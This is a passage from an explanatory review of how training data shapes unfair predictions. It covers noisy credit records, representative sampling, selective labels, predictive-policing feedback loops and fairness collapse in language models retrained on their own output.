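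The third experiment predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, of which only 18% were about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted curves had almost equal floors, 0.0013 and 0.0011, so Chen and colleagues concluded that more reviews of women's books might close the gap completely. However, a floor of 0.0011 is about 1/200 of the error they observed for men's books, and would mean that a review's text predicts its rating almost perfectly. Adding examples from one group also raises that group's share of the data, and *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) cites studies in which increasing a subgroup's share had little or no effect on the model's accuracy for that subgroup.

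### Thin credit files

Unequal noise also affects who gets a mortgage. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied US credit records from 2009 to 2017, using data on 50 million people. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and used the credit bureau's estimates of income. Because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, in the two years after applying. A widely used credit score predicted these missed payments less well for disadvantaged groups. Its AUROC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

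Blattner and Nelson considered three explanations. Approximation error, which is similar to misfit, means that the scoring model doesn't capture a group's pattern. Data error means that the group's records are less informative. Irreducible error is the error that would remain even with ideal records. In Chen and colleagues' terms, data error and irreducible error are both mostly noise, but better records could remove the data error.

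To test for approximation error, they trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 features. Neither training separate models for each group nor weighting the groups equally changed the accuracy gap much. Features predicted default in much the same way in each group, so aggregation bias was not the main problem.

The credit records themselves mattered more. For people with only one or two past or current credit accounts, the score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have such thin files, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which also made the score less accurate. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of credit file by thickness, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in how common these types were in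 each group accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. These percentages are approximate, and the types of file may also differ in ways the records do not show.

The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past defaults. Adding data on payday loans did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson think less stable incomes may make first defaults harder to predict in disadvantaged groups, but their evidence for this is only suggestive.

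They also estimated how much the noise affects lending, using a model of how a lender combines a credit score with other information. Banks lend more just before regulators examine whether they serve all parts of their communities, and the researchers used this increase to learn about applicants on the margin of approval. In the model, the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise for both groups would reduce the disparity in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who would otherwise have been rejected even though lending to them made economic sense.

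### Measuring the three parts

Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on many random resamples of its data. Noise is much harder to measure because many features are continuous or numerous, so few people share exactly the same values. Chen and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions about the data, no method is guaranteed to approach the true noise at any known rate. On the Adult data, estimates of the noise for men ranged from 10% to 19% with one method and from 0.1% to 4% with another. Misfit is hard to measure for the same reason, because measuring it requires knowing the best possible prediction.

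Some newer methods look for indirect signs of noise. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) records the probability $p$ that a model gives to each example's correct label at successive stages of training, then averages $p(1-p)$. This score is highest, at 0.25, when $p$ stays at 50% throughout training. Adding a useful feature lowers the score, so the score helps developers decide which features to collect. But $p$ may also stay near 50% because the model is too rigid to fit the pattern, so a high score doesn't always indicate noise.

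*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) approximates a learning curve for each group from less than 10% of a dataset, and compares it with a curve for the groups combined. If the combined data are as easy to learn as the larger group's data, the smaller group probably just has too few examples. If combining the groups makes learning harder, the smaller group's cases are probably more varied, and the paper recommends collecting new data from that group alone. Choosing additional chest X-rays this way reduced the gap in AUROC by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. However, the curves measure how well a network can compress and reconstruct the data, which is only indirect evidence of how hard a diagnosis is.

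*FairTree* (2026) presents a tool that divides error gaps into "bias" and "variance", but it uses "variance" to mean the spread of a model's errors within a group. That spread includes noise, so a high value does not show that more data would help.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the labels are correct, so their analysis would not reveal biased ratings like those in the hiring example.

### Is the gap real?

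If a single model has different error rates for two groups, the gap may be due to chance in the training data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 logistic regressions on different subsamples of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending. All 100 models made the same prediction for one person, but their predictions for another were split. With random forests, predictions for nearly a quarter of people were effectively arbitrary. When Cooper and colleagues combined many models and made no prediction for people on whom the models' outputs differed too much, error gaps between groups nearly vanished on all but two benchmarks, one of which was the Adult dataset.

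The size of these gaps is uncertain because Cooper and colleagues may have calculated error rates in an unusual way. On the Adult data, they report false negative rates of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, while Chen and colleagues report 38.8% and 44.8% for the same type of model. Cooper and colleagues seem to have divided the number of missed high earners by everyone in the group, rather than only its high earners, since 30% of men have high incomes and 38.8% of that 30% is 11.6% of all men. This calculation can shrink a gap or, as here, reverse it.

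Chance also affects the accuracy measured on a small test set. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit of a content moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items in an unknown language and 4 of 46 in English. The gap is 8 percentage points, but it would almost disappear with one fewer mistake in the unknown language. The audit did not count the gap as real, but it had only about an 11% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. According to a formula in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026), an audit would need about 290 safe items from each group to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

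A gap that fails a significance test may still be real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap in groups of different sizes, and the test detected it in about 9% of runs for groups of 5 and about 95% for groups of 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a disparity must be to be statistically significant in a group of a given size. In the smallest groups, even an extreme disparity may not be significant. For groups too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how group membership could affect the outcome, and any documented past practice.

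## Does a more representative dataset give fairer predictions?

People call a dataset "representative" in at least three senses. It may mirror the population, so that each group makes up the same share of the dataset as it does of the population. It may be balanced, with equal numbers from each group. Or it may have good coverage, with enough examples of every kind of case that matters for the prediction, such as every form of a disease at every age.

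Suppose researchers draw a perfectly representative sample of 10,000 patients from a population in which a minority makes up 5%. The sample contains 500 minority patients. If one patient in ten in each group has the disease of interest, 50 of those 500 are ill. If one ill patient in twenty has an unusual form of the disease, the sample contains almost 50 majority patients with that form but only two or three minority patients, from whom a model can learn very little.

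Balancing the sample would raise that number to about 25, but it can still leave some groups underrepresented. Lin, Gupta and Jagadish point out in *Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers* that a dataset may include enough women and enough Black people, but few Black women. In the extreme case, a sample of 5,000 White women and 5,000 Black men is balanced by both sex and race but contains no Black women.

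### Evidence that scarcity hurts

The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 and led to a risk score for coronary heart disease that doctors widely used. Its original participants were nearly all White, and it started recruiting more diverse participants in 1994. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the score predicted risk inaccurately in non-White populations. Other researchers later kept the same risk factors but estimated their weights from racially diverse groups, and the predictions were then about equally good across racial groups. Since the risk factors stayed the same, missing risk factors were probably not the main problem. The original data had too few non-White participants to show that these groups needed different weights.

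*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their programs had failed, which often improved overall accuracy as well. This suggests that having too little data on these groups was part of the problem, although outsiders could not inspect the original training data, and the companies may have changed other things at the same time.

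Many developers have used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to train image models. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 study that found about 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in photographs from under-represented countries.

Face recognition has improved since these studies, but differences between groups remain in some systems. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found them in most of the programs it tested. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested a program that British police use to search their national database for a face. The laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 police images, with roughly equal numbers of women and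 men from three ethnic groups.

The results depended on how similar two faces had to be to count as a match. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches, but the program found only 87% of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 91% of White people and 98% of Asian people.

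The police were using an old version of the program. Its maker says upgrades have greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Tests of two other programs found smaller differences. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the program chosen for a new national service can run at settings that give high accuracy and no significant differences between groups. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that a March 2026 test found no significant differences at two of the three thresholds considered.

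These results do not show how much of the remaining difference comes from training data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training images as one possible cause of differences in false matches. Missed matches depend more on photo quality, and poor lighting or a badly angled camera can affect some groups more than others.

### How to divide a fixed collection budget

Rolf and colleagues extend the learning curves from the previous section. In their model, a group's error depends on its own number of training examples, $n_g$, and on the total number from all groups, $n$:

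$$E_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term is error that only the group's own data can reduce, and the second is error that data from any group can reduce. As before, $\delta_g$ is the floor on the error, and the exponents set how fast the error falls. In the pasta example, everyone's data would help estimate the shared slope, but only athletes' data would help estimate the starting level for athletes. If each group has a separate model, $\tau_g$ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, $\sigma_g$ is zero and the mix of groups makes no difference.

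Suppose a developer can afford a fixed number of examples and wants the lowest average error across the population, in which group $g$ has share $\gamma_g$. One more example from group $g$ lowers the average error by an amount proportional to $\gamma_g \sigma_g^2 / n_g^{p+1}$. The best division makes this amount equal for all groups, because otherwise the developer could gain by moving an example from one group to another. The group's best share of the sample is therefore

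$$\frac{n_g}{n} = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

The exponent $1/(p+1)$ is less than 1, which pulls the shares closer together. If $\sigma$ is the same for every group, a small group should get more than its population share, even if the developer cares only about average error.

The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 examples when a minority makes up 5% of the population, $\sigma^2$ is 1 for both groups and $p$ is 0.5. The errors shown include only the part that depends on each group's own data.

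| Sample | Minority examples | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the population | 500 | 4.5% | 1.0% | 1.20% |
| Lowest average error | 1,231 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.16% |
| Balanced | 5,000 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.41% |

The sample with the lowest average error reduces the minority's error by more than a third compared with a sample that mirrors the population, and barely changes the majority's. The balanced sample closes the gap in error between the two groups but has the highest average error. A sample that mirrored the population would need 190,000 people to bring the minority's error down to 1.0%. If the minority's $\sigma^2$ were four times the majority's, the minority would have to make up 26% of the sample to give the lowest average error.

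Rolf and colleagues tested the model on five datasets by keeping the total number of examples fixed and changing each group's share. Average error barely changed across a wide middle range of shares, while the errors of individual groups often changed a lot. So developers may often be able to improve predictions for a group with little loss of overall accuracy.

The value of other groups' data varied. In a task using photographs of animals and vehicles, almost all the improvement for each group came from its own examples. With photographs of skin lesions, data from older patients improved predictions for younger ones, but data from younger patients did little to improve predictions for older ones.

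The formula is hard to use because its parameters are difficult to estimate. Rolf and colleagues took pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews from two genres, and used each one to choose the mix of genres for a larger dataset. On average, this gave a lower error for the genre with the higher error than a mirror or a balanced sample did, without raising the average error. But when the larger dataset had 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilot samples.

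### When a more representative sample does not help

Borza and colleagues trained models on six public datasets covering bar exam results, loan repayment, recovery in intensive care, salaries in Texas, US incomes and local crime rates. They measured how representative a dataset was by how far its group shares were from a target. For example, a dataset that is 25% male and 60% young is 0.15 away from a target of 30% male and 70% young. The target need not match the population, and when they compared methods of collecting data, they aimed for an equal split between groups.

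The researchers measured unfairness as the difference in AUROC between two groups. For some datasets, they also compared the shares of positive and negative cases that the model classified correctly. In the main experiments, each training set had 2,000 records, and one group's share varied from 0% to 100%. The researchers built these sets in two ways. In direct sampling, they picked records from the whole dataset to get the desired mix. In site-based sampling, they could only choose sites, such as hospitals or law schools, and received a random sample of the people there.

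With direct sampling, giving a group a larger share of the training data improved predictions for that group or made little difference, but it often did not close the gap between groups. In the intensive care data, some mix of younger and older patients gave equal AUROC for both. No mix did so for ethnicity or gender, and the same group had the higher AUROC in every mix.

When Borza and colleagues sampled training data by site to raise the share of one ethnic group or gender above its share of the test data, predictions became worse for everyone, including that group. Their sampling method gave much the same result as an ideal method that knew each site's composition, so they attribute the problem to sampling by site rather than to their method. One likely reason is that getting more of a group means relying on the few hospitals where it is common, and those hospitals may have unusual patients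 or practices.

Borza and colleagues also tried repeatedly adding data to help whichever group the model was serving worse. This reduced the gaps, but the resulting datasets often over-represented the majority. Overall, they conclude that "more representative datasets rarely yield fairer classifiers". The site-based results support a warning against over-sampling a scarce group, but the direct sampling results do not show that more data on a group harms it.

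To explain why representativeness and fairness can conflict, they analyse a model with one feature, such as a test score. A person has the outcome if their score plus some random noise exceeds a threshold, which the model must estimate for each group. Let $s_g$ be the standard deviation of the noise in group $g$. The expected error gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(\frac{s_0}{\sqrt{n_0}} - \frac{s_1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right)$$

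The gap is zero only if $n_0/n_1 = s_0^2/s_1^2$. If group 0 has three times as much noise as group 1, it needs nine times as many examples, whatever its share of the population. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a representative sample gives equal errors only if the minority's noise is about 23% of the majority's.

The formula probably overstates how much collecting more data helps. Its proof defines error as the distance between the estimated threshold and the true one, which approaches zero as the sample grows. This leaves out the errors that noise causes even at the correct threshold. Those errors could help explain why the gaps in the intensive care data persisted at every mix.

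Gaps between groups can also persist because a model fits the data poorly. On the US income data, changing each group's share of the training data had little effect except near 0% and 100%. Using more and deeper decision trees narrowed the gap between the percentages of female and male high earners the model correctly identified, and overall accuracy tended to rise too.

### Why data from a new source can hurt

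The easiest way to get more examples is often to combine datasets from several places. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tried this in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using records from intensive care units at 12 US hospitals. They trained models to predict deaths using data from 1,500 patients at one hospital, then added data from 1,500 patients at another. This raised AUROC at the first hospital by 0.08 for one pair of hospitals and lowered it by 0.01 for another pair.

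Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would perform at another. How easily a classifier could tell the two hospitals' records apart was a better predictor, although the correlation was only −0.30. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals by this measure raised AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

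Changes in fairness did not always match changes in overall performance. At that hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals widened the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 20 to 45 percentage points. At another hospital, the same strategy reduced the gap from 33 points to 5. Each test set had only 400 patients, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

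Adding a data source can do particular harm if the model can use an image's source to guess its label. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this with four collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. They trained a network on one collection, then on that collection plus a second, and tested both versions on images from both sources. They split the test images into four groups, by source and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded the accuracy for the group that did worst. Adding the second collection lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though it made the training data more like the test data.

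The collections had very different rates of disease. For example, fluid around the lungs appeared in 40% of the images in one collection but only 6% in another. Suppose a faint shadow is twice as common in patients with fluid as in those without. A patient with this shadow then has a 57% chance of having fluid in the first collection and an 11% chance in the second. A model that can recognise which collection an image came from may therefore diagnose fluid when it detects the shadow in the first collection, but not in the second. This can improve average accuracy, but the model misses more ill patients in the second collection and gives more false alarms in the first.

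A network identified which of the four collections an X-ray came from 73% of the time, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from its centre. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where the worst group's accuracy fell, accuracy rose for cases that one could guess correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others. We would expect this pattern if the model had used the hospital as a shortcut.

Discarding some healthy patients' images to equalise the disease rates improved 45 of the 47 results, but the combined data then did better than a single source in only 33 of those. Rolf and colleagues found a simpler case in which leaving out a source was better. One study had supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Removing that study's images from the training data raised AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

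The same problem could undermine an attempt to improve representation. Suppose developers add images from a hospital because it treats many minority patients, but the disease is rarer there. The model may learn to associate that hospital's images with healthy patients, and then miss the disease in some of the patients the new data were supposed to help.

### When representation is the main problem

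Adding examples of a group helps most when its members follow a pattern that the model cannot learn from other people but can detect with the available features. Framingham seems to fit, since the same risk factors worked about equally well once their weights came from diverse groups. The intensive care data do not, because no mix of patients closed the gaps by ethnicity or gender. Better features or a different model would be more promising there.

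An unusual mix of outcomes within a group does not prove that the group is badly sampled. In the COMPAS data, Lin and colleagues looked at people aged 25 to 45 with more than three previous offences. Of these, 882 reoffended and 397 did not, a ratio of 2.2, compared with 0.64 in neighbouring groups. A decision tree wrongly predicted that 96.5% of those who did not reoffend would. Lin and colleagues treat the unusual ratio as a fault in data collection, but people with long criminal records may really reoffend more often. If so, a more even ratio would make the model underestimate their risk.

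Randomly over-sampling a minority avoids this problem because it doesn't change how often the outcome occurs within the minority. But random sampling from existing records cannot include people whom an earlier decision excluded from those records, such as rejected loan applicants.

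## How do past decisions determine who is missing from the data?

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them. Its records have no repayment label for anyone it turned down, yet a model trained on those records will score every future applicant. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Colleges see grades only for the students they admit, and courts learn whether defendants would miss a trial date only by releasing them. Some form of selection bias affects most of the benchmark datasets that Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined in *The Fragility of Fairness*.

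### When officers use information they do not record

Suppose 100 loan applicants from group B have identical recorded features, such as income and past debts. Fifty of them make a good impression in interviews, and 45 of those (90%) would repay. Only 25 of the other 50 (50%) would repay, so the repayment rate for all 100 is 70%. Loan officers who distrust group B approve only the applicants who make a good impression, and nobody records the impression.

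The bank's records now show 50 Bs with these features, 90% of whom repaid. A model trained on the records gives every such B a score of 90%, which is 20 points too high. Suppose the officers approved every A with the same features, and 70% of them repaid. If the bank then lends to anyone with a score above 80%, it will approve all of these Bs and none of the As, although the two groups are equally likely to repay. Testing the model on held-back loans would not reveal the mistake, because those loans also went only to people the officers approved.

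Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this result. Let $\mu$ be the true repayment rate for people with certain recorded features, and let $U$ be how far the officer's extra information raises or lowers one person's chance of repaying. If officers approve people whose $U$ is at least $T$, the best model trained on approved loans gives a score of

$$\mu + \mathbb{E}[U \mid U \ge T]$$

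In the example, this is 70% plus 20 points. Officers who are more prejudiced against a group set a higher $T$ for it, which raises the second term, so the model favours that group more. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". The reversal requires accurate labels and extra information that predicts repayment. If a good impression did not predict repayment, approved Bs would repay at the same rate as all Bs, and the score would be correct.

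The model's score can also be too low. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, note that some applicants choose another lender, and that the most creditworthy may have more alternatives. Suppose the bank offers loans to all 100 Bs, but 40 of the 50 who made a good impression take a better offer elsewhere. Of the 60 who remain, about 34 repay. The model now gives Bs a score of 57%, 13 points too low.

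Whether a high score helps or hurts people depends on the outcome the model predicts. When police search people who behave suspiciously, a model trained on those searches overestimates how often people in general carry contraband. If officers are so prejudiced that they search every Black pedestrian, the overestimate disappears for Black people but remains for White people.

Rambachan and Roth simulated the effect of prejudiced searches on a model's predictions, using records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which included over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They treated officers' stated reasons for a stop as information the model could not use, and removed some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice against Black people grew, a model trained to predict which searches found contraband put fewer Black people in the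 riskiest half. A model trained to predict whom officers searched put more Black people in that half, because its label was the prejudiced decision.

### When selection does no damage

Selection does not bias the scores if it meets two conditions. First, it must depend only on recorded features and chance. If officers approve half of low-income applicants by lottery and all high-income applicants, the approved low-income borrowers are typical of low-income applicants. The model has fewer of them to learn from, which increases variance, but it does not systematically score them too high or too low.

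Second, the selected cases must include some of every kind. If loan officers never lend to anyone with an income below 20,000 dollars, the bank has no records of how such people repay, and the model must extrapolate from richer borrowers. Its predictions for poorer applicants may be correct, but the bank cannot check them against its own data.

Even under these conditions, the model must be flexible enough to fit the pattern. A straight line fitted to a curve depends on which part of the curve has the most examples, and selection changes which part that is.

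### A model that is fair only to the people selected

Even when scores are correct, error rates measured on selected people may not apply to everyone. Suppose 200 applicants in each group would repay, half with high credit scores and half with low ones. Past lenders approved all 200 in group A. In group B, they approved all 100 high scorers but only 25 of the low scorers, chosen by lottery.

A developer considers lending only to high scorers. In the records, this rule approves 100 of the 200 people in group A who repaid (50%) and 100 of the 125 in group B who repaid (80%). To close the gap, the developer also approves 60% of low scorers in group A, and the rule now appears to approve 80% of reliable borrowers in each group. But among all applicants, it approves 80% of reliable borrowers in group A and only 50% in group B. The original rule approved 50% in both groups, so the adjustment made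 it unfair to group B, which past lenders had screened more harshly.

Kallus and Zhou call the problem "residual unfairness" and prove conditions under which it disadvantages the same group as the original decisions. They also studied stop-and-frisk, training a model to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon was innocent. They adjusted the model to wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the stop records. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct, they found that the model would still wrongly target 11% of innocent White people, but 14% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent White Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people whom police stopped were typical in all other recorded respects.

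Rambachan and Roth find that prejudiced selection can make a model more lenient, while Kallus and Zhou find that it can make a supposedly fair model harsher. These results are compatible because they concern different problems, which can both affect the same dataset. Rambachan and Roth study scores that are wrong because officers used unrecorded information, whereas Kallus and Zhou study error rates that are wrong because the selected people have a different mix of scores, even if each score is right.

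Developers also have to decide who counts as the whole population. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm so well known for discrimination that women don't apply. Its hiring may look fair when compared with its applicant pool, because its past decisions have already changed who applies.

### Patients who never had a test

Medical records often contain no separate category for people whom nobody tested. If a developer treats the absence of a diagnosis as a sign of health, untested patients who are ill become healthy examples. Here is an invented case in which two groups have the same rate of disease but doctors test one less often:

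| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Tested | 500 | 200 |
| Ill patients found by testing | 80 | 50 |
| Apparent risk if untested patients are left out | 16% | 25% |
| Apparent risk if untested patients count as healthy | 8% | 5% |

When doctors test group A widely but test only the patients in group B who look most ill, leaving untested patients out of the data makes group B seem sicker than group A. Counting untested patients as healthy makes group B seem healthier. Rambachan and Roth prove that a model trained with this second method inherits the bias of the original decisions. In their stop-and-frisk simulation, counting everyone whom police did not search as carrying nothing made the model harsher on Black people as police prejudice grew. In medicine, the same method harms the group that doctors test less, because the model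 will miss more of that group's illness.

A disease can be far more common than its recorded diagnoses suggest. Martin and colleagues found that few UK men with G6PD deficiency have been diagnosed, so a model trained on recorded diagnoses would learn to classify nearly all of them as healthy. If doctors then used the model to decide whom to test, they would find even fewer cases in the groups whose risk it underestimates, and the next version would be trained on those results.

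### How patrols shape the records that direct them

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied a similar loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using a model with two districts and one police officer. Each day, the officer goes to one district, with a probability equal to that district's share of all recorded crimes, and nobody records crime in the other district. If the officer finds and records a crime, a return visit to that district becomes more likely.

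Even if the two districts have equal crime rates, the records will never show it, because the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If each district starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely. If they start with 60 and 40 recorded crimes, the split will probably stay close to 60:40.

If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose a visit to district A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to district B 11% of the time. With equal patrols, 52.4% of new records come from B, which is B's correct share. But once patrols follow that share, B has more visits and more crimes per visit, so 54.8% of new records come from B. Patrols then shift further toward B, and in the long run they all go there.

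Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they reach the police from both districts every day. Let $s$ be district A's true share of crime. Let $\kappa$ be the total rate of reported crime in both districts divided by the difference in their rates of discovered crime, with each type of crime weighted by its importance in the data. District A's long-run share of patrols is then

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - s\kappa}$$

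With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, $\kappa$ is 21, and district B receives 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. The error is small, but the formula assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how often it happens. In a simulation of Bogotá by other researchers, models predicted too few hotspots where victims reported fewer crimes.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated the loop with figures from Oakland, California. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the district with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the district with the second most. When the simulation added only crimes that officers discovered to the records, all patrols ended up in the first district. Including reported crimes reduced the error but did not remove it. The error disappeared when the researchers discarded a share of each district's discovered crimes equal to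 its share of patrols, for example 90% for a district that received 90% of patrols.

### The Oakland simulation and its critics

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?*, an earlier study by Lum and Isaac (2016). They tested the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crimes would occur. They combined a national drug survey with a simulated population of Oakland to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

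Researchers ran a predictive policing algorithm on police drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was similar. To study feedback, the researchers then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The added crimes widened the gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places.

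The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that the study used no predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Critics also note that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that it used crime reports instead of arrests. They add that people may take drugs away from home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crimes happen.

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied to the last three objections. The Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because surveys offered an independent comparison. The feedback result does not depend on the map of drug users, though it does depend on the assumed 20% increase.

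The main evidence from real patrols comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice made at random. The data were reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found that the shares of arrests by racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests in the algorithm's areas were about double those in the analysts' areas, but arrests per crime were no higher.

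The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more unequal than the analysts did, but it cannot show whether the analysts' patrols were fair. It is also a weak test of feedback, because it did not measure how patrols would concentrate over years of use, and the algorithm's data did not include arrests. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for drug offences or other crimes that police record mainly at their own discretion.

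*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with two simpler methods of finding crime hotspots. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore in eight scenarios that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. All three methods produced feedback. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios and had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five.

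Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias grew faster and might worsen over a longer period. But by one of their measures, the racial gap grew fastest under a simple hotspot method in five of the eight scenarios. In some scenarios, patrols shifted toward White neighbourhoods. So feedback can occur without machine learning, and it does not always harm the same group.

### Models trained on the output of other models

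Language models can enter a similar loop when people publish text that a model wrote and developers later collect it as training data. Repeated training on such text can cause "model collapse", in which rare words and ideas disappear and quality falls. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether this training also widens gaps between groups.

Researchers trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies by continuing the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of the human ones. The researchers trained it on these new biographies and repeated the process for five rounds. After each round, they measured how often the model recognised the correct profession in real biographies of men and women, and combined the gaps between the two across all professions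 into one score.

This score rose from 13.2 after training on human text to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. Existing associations grew stronger, so the model became relatively better at recognising women who were nurses and men who were professors. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed after the first round, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the growing gap. By the fifth round, its score on that test had fallen from 42% to 32%.

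The effect was less consistent when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The score rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, as the model became worse at recognising professions in general. When the researchers started each round from a fresh copy of the model, the score ended at about 18 or 19, depending on how they generated the text. This suggests the generated text itself widened the gap, even without repeated updates to the same model. Larger models may behave differently. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) cites a study in which repeatedly continuing a text increased bias by 15% to 30% over several generations.

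It is unclear how much human data would prevent this. Proskurina and colleagues cite research in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced model collapse, but that research concerned general output quality. In their own main experiment, the gap grew even though nearly half of the text in each round was human-written. That human text came from the openings of the original biographies, which were the same each time, and the researchers did not test different shares of fresh human text. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that adding real data works poorly at scale, and that collapse will particularly harm speakers of languages with little text.

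There may be no single safe share of human text in training data. Suppose a model widens the gap in its training data by 10% each round, and a share $h$ of each round's data is fresh human text with a constant gap. If $h$ is below about 9%, the gap grows without limit. If $h$ is 20%, the gap in the training data levels off at 1.67 times the human gap, and if $h$ is 50%, at 1.11 times. A model that amplified gaps more strongly would need more human text.

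Generated data can also help if developers control what they generate. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) trained classifiers on 40,000 generated images, balanced by sex and age, plus different numbers of real ones. With about 20,000 real images, the classifier matched the average performance of one trained on all 58,499 real images. With only 500 real images, adding the generated ones made performance worse. The experiment covered a single round of training, so it does not show what would happen if later image generators were trained on the generated images.

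## What happens when the recorded outcome differs from the real one?

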